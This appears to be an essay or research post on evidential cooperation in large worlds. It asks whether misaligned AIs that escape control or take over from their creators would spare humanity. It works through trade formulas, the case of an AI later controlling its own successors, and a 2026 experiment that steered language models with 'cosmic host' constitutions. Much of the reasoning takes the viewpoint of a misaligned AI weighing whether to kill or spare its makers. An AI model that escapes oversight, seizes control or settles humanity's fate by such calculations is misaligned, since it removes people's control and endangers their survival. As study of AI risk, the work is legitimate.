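An AI has reason to cooperate with distant AIs only if it cares about things it will never see. A paperclip maximizer does if it values paperclips everywhere, but an AI that wants only its own reward does not. The AI must also be uncertain about how the others behave. Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that agents using evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned. A superintelligence that had already worked out how distant AIs treat their creators would learn nothing more about them from its own choice.

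### What misaligned AIs gain from one another's mercy

In his notes *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to create superintelligent AI, so AIs could be a large share of potential cooperators. If most of these AIs are misaligned, an AI from Earth may learn more about their choices from its own than it otherwise would. Finnveden thinks human choices reveal less about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they face are probably less similar to ours. By the same reasoning, an AI that has just escaped human control should most closely resemble AIs elsewhere that have just escaped their own creators' control.

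But a closer connection helps only if the AI wants the others to make the same choice. When a paperclip maximizer spares humanity, it gets evidence that other paperclip maximizers spare their creators too, which leaves each of them with slightly fewer resources for paperclips. It also gets evidence that obelisk builders spare theirs, which doesn't affect the number of paperclips. So the more its choice reveals about other maximizers, the fewer paperclips it should expect across the universe if it spares humanity.

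Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, states the general condition. He sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances. An agent gains from a compromise if

Σ (share of each other type × what the agent gains from that type's cooperation) > share of its own type × what it loses when its own type compromises

The shares are the agent's beliefs about who else exists. If there are very many agents, what it does for itself in its own region is too small to matter. If every agent is of the same type, the left-hand side is zero and no trade is possible.

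A rule of mercy among indifferent AIs fails for a slightly different reason. The AIs may have many different goals, but if none involves creators, the left-hand side is still zero. They could gain from other arrangements, such as trading paperclips for obelisks, but these would give an AI another use for the matter in its creators' planet. The objection therefore succeeds against ECL if every AI in the pool is misaligned and indifferent.

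### What aligned AIs could offer in return

Finnveden suggests that ECL might lead a misaligned AI to give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. This would require some distant agents to value preserving civilizations like humanity more than other uses of the same resources. Aligned AIs are the obvious candidates, especially if their makers had feared losing control. They could reward merciful AIs by making things those AIs might want, such as paperclips or obelisks, in their own territory, without ever finding out which AIs had been merciful.

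Finnveden doesn't work out the terms of this exchange, but a simple extension of Treutlein's condition supplies them. Let *m* be the misaligned share of the AIs in the pool. Each misaligned AI gives up *c* by sparing its creators, and each aligned AI spends *g* on the misaligned AIs' goals, divided according to how common those goals are. An aligned AI values each spared species at *v*. All three amounts are fractions of one civilization's resources. Finally, let *r* be how much an AI's choice reveals about the other group, relative to how much it reveals about AIs that share its own values. Misaligned AIs gain from the exchange if

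(1 − *m*)*rg* > *mc*

and aligned AIs gain if

*mrv* > (1 − *m*)*g*

Some value of *g* satisfies both conditions whenever

*r*²*v* > *c*

The misalignment rate cancels out. If 99 percent of AIs are misaligned, there are few aligned AIs to compensate them, so each aligned AI must give more. But the resources it gives then save 99 species, so it should be willing to give more. If *r* is 1 and sparing humanity takes a billionth of an AI's resources, each aligned AI has to give about a ten-millionth of its own. The number of different misaligned goals doesn't matter either. If paperclip maximizers are rare, they receive little of what aligned AIs give, but there are also few of them to give up resources.

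This makes the objection's first claim, that most successors are misaligned, much less damaging, but only up to a point. Aligned AIs cannot give away more than they own, and with *r* at 1, the exchange fails if fewer than about one AI in a billion is aligned. So Soares's worry that survivors would be too few to provide for everyone who failed applies here too. Most aligned AIs may also serve makers who care nothing for other species, and then only the rest would contribute.

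### How much a choice reveals about minds with other goals

The exchange depends heavily on *r*, which enters the final condition twice because each side discounts what it expects from the other. If *r* is a tenth, an aligned AI must value a distant species at more than a ten-millionth of its resources. Matolcsi thought many people would give about that much to stop an AI from killing everyone they know, and they might well offer less for strangers. If *r* is a thousandth, the threshold rises to a thousandth of the aligned AI's resources.

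Treutlein finds a similar "double decrease" in a model with two types, equal resources and square-root returns. When agents of each type believe that half of the others are of the opposite type, both types gain about 41 percent from cooperating. The gain falls to 0.6 percent if they believe a tenth are, and to about 0.005 percent if they believe a hundredth are. It falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Treutlein argues that these beliefs can also reflect an agent's doubts about whether others reason similarly, so a small share may mean either that the other type is rare or that its choices have little to do with the agent's own.

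There is a plausible case that *r* is high, because the argument for cooperating is nearly the same whatever an agent values. A paperclip maximizer that finds it convincing therefore has evidence that AIs with other goals do too. But Finnveden suggests that an agent's decision may mostly be evidence about what especially similar agents do, and that shared values may be part of what makes them similar. He was discussing humans who disagree about whether to prioritize preventing suffering or creating good lives. He was quite uncertain even about them, but guessed that a person's decision is at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with the other values as about people who share their own. An aligned AI and a paperclip maximizer presumably differ much more than these two groups do.

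DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. He doubts that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. If he is right, a misaligned AI's choice would mainly be evidence about the choices of AIs with the same goal, which are the AIs it would least want to give resources away.

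*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts ECL in theory but argues that its practical use rests on questionable premises. An agent would need counterparts with different values, and would have to know what those values are, how common each is, and how to act on them. A superintelligence would be better than people at answering these questions. Oesterheld wanted humanity to ensure that its smarter descendants cooperate in this way, partly because they would be better at finding out how to benefit others. But the more a superintelligence learned about the other agents, the less evidence its own choice would give it about theirs.

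### Finnveden's estimates

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, has tried to put numbers on how much ECL should widen people's concern for strangers. He imagines choosing between something that benefits one's own values and something that benefits the values of a random distant civilization, and assumes that other civilizations face much the same choice. Let *f* be the average overlap between one's own values and those of other civilizations. Let *a* be one's average influence on their choices, giving more weight to civilizations with similar values, and *b* the same average giving more weight to those with different values. (Influence here means only that one's own choice makes theirs more likely.) ECL then multiplies the importance of benefiting a random civilization by

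1 + (*b* ÷ *a*) × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

For evolved aliens, Finnveden puts *f* at about 18 percent. He gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonism, which he supposes a third of evolved civilizations would share. Otherwise his values will be complex, and he would care about benefits to aliens a tenth as much as benefits to his own values. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b* ÷ *a* and tries one third. These inputs give a factor of about 2.5. He calls the inputs wild guesses and suspects that with more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10.

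Those figures leave out misaligned AIs. If they were included, his concern for distant civilizations would be "not much more", and at most double. He assumes that misaligned AIs don't greatly outnumber civilizations with evolved values, and that humans have less reason to cooperate with the AIs.

The objection is that the first assumption is false. Suppose misaligned AIs outnumber the rest by 99 to 1, and a human choice gives a tenth as much evidence about each of them as about each of the others. People would then have about ten times as much total influence on misaligned AIs as on everyone else, and the limit of a doubling would no longer follow. In such a universe, ECL could give people a strong reason to care about what misaligned AIs want.

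The same formula applies to an AI deciding what to do with humanity. Finnveden notes that concern from ECL roughly adds to the concern an agent already has, so it makes the largest relative difference to agents that start with little. If *b* ÷ *a* is a third, an AI with no concern for other civilizations would come to value benefits to them about a third as much as benefits to itself. In the objector's universe, however, the typical beneficiary is another misaligned AI, which would prefer more of its favourite product to the survival of a species on Earth. ECL would lead an AI to serve the pool's values, so creators would matter to it only as much as the pool cares about them.

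### An AI as a future creator

An AI that expects to become a creator could also have a selfish interest in a rule that protects creators. An AI that has just taken over from humans will probably want to build something more capable than itself, and may then face the problem of controlling it, which its own makers failed to solve. If its successor escapes control, the AI will be in the position that humanity is in now. This argument is an extrapolation from ECL, whose proponents mostly discuss exchanges between distant agents rather than between generations of AI.

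In this case, the choices of AIs that have recently taken over reveal the most about one another. Most of these AIs have yet to build their successors, so the rule could be useful even to a pool of only misaligned AIs. A successor might also resemble its maker closely enough that the maker's choice is evidence of what the successor will do.

Whether the rule is worth following depends on what an AI would get out of being spared. Suppose that it leaves its creators a billionth of its resources, that there is a 1 percent chance its own successor will escape, and that choosing mercy raises the chance of the successor's mercy by ten percentage points. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the same treatment would leave it a billionth of what it had. Its expected gain is

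0.01 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹²

which is a thousandth of what it gives up. Making the rule more generous doesn't help, because the AI would then have to give more as well.

The result is very different for an AI with resource-satiable goals. If a billionth of its resources would give it 90 percent of what it wants, it expects to gain 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about a thousandth of its maximum satisfaction. Giving up a billionth now would reduce its satisfaction by far less than that. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that mainly wants to survive or finish some limited project, and very weak for a paperclip maximizer.

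Even an AI with satiable goals might look for a narrower rule, such as that AIs deserve to be spared by their successors but biological creatures don't. But a more advanced successor could adopt a rule that protects AIs like itself and excludes its maker. If the AI excludes humans because they are slow and weak, that is evidence that its successor will exclude it for the same reason. A rule with some independent basis would be safer for the AI. It might, for instance, protect only creators that can reason about ECL, though some humans would qualify.

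An AI can also reduce its need for the rule by improving itself in small steps, verifying that each new version keeps its goals, or refusing to build a successor it cannot check. If this lowers the chance of losing control from 1 percent to one in a billion, even the AI with satiable goals would lose more by showing mercy than it could expect to gain. An AI that has just watched its creators fail to control it has reason to think the problem is difficult, but it may also think it is better at solving it than they were.

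### Language models and cosmic norms

Tests of existing language models can at least show whether AIs that understand this kind of reasoning tend to act on it. The 2026 project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could steer such models towards ECL and the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host.

The experimenters started from a list of principles based on an early constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its models. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments. Five represented schools of ethics, such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A language model combined the amendments into constitutions that assigned either 10 or 90 percent credence to the existence of a host and its norms. The experimenters then put these constitutions into the prompts of models including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and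 Flash, GPT-5.1 and 5.4, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1.

Each model judged 30 scenarios that language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myth. It ranked three options, one favouring human welfare, one favouring reducing suffering, and one favouring the cosmic host's norms. Without a constitution, Claude models tended to favour human welfare and GPT models tended to favour reducing suffering. Almost every model usually ranked the cosmic option last.

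Gemini was a partial exception. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the cosmic option first in 18 percent of its answers and last in 66 percent. Under the 90 percent constitution the figures were 35 and 53 percent, so it still ranked the option last more often than first. The 10 percent constitution lowered its share of first-place rankings by 15 percentage points. Under the 90 percent constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 moved towards the cosmic option by only 4 and 3 points, and GPT-5.1 moved away from it. Most tests had three runs, or ninety answers for each model and constitution, so a shift of 3 points is about three answers.

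Gemini 3 Pro moved even further, by 25 points, under a constitution that mentioned neither aliens nor simulations and had it choose policies as though for many similar agents. The experimenters took this as a sign that the model responded to the logic of the instructions and not just to mentions of aliens and simulations. But that constitution also left out a rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which may explain some of the difference. In one scenario, about an engine that ran on the suffering of simulated beings, the rule led several models to abandon the cosmic option they had otherwise chosen.

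Accepting the reasoning didn't always lead a model to adopt the norms. The 90 percent constitution barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's choices in the scenarios, but it moved the model's answers on a separate set of decision problems 12 points towards those of evidential decision theory. A misaligned AI might likewise understand evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and still act on other priorities.

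The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether alien AIs would spare their creators. All the models had learned from human writing, and their developers had then trained them to be helpful and avoid harm, so a preference for human welfare is expected. An alien AI would have learned from other makers, and a misaligned one might not have kept what its makers tried to teach it. The host's norms also conflicted with human welfare in the scenarios, whereas an AI that spared humanity because of ECL would serve both, so a model that ranked the cosmic option last might have been protecting the same people a rule of mercy would protect.
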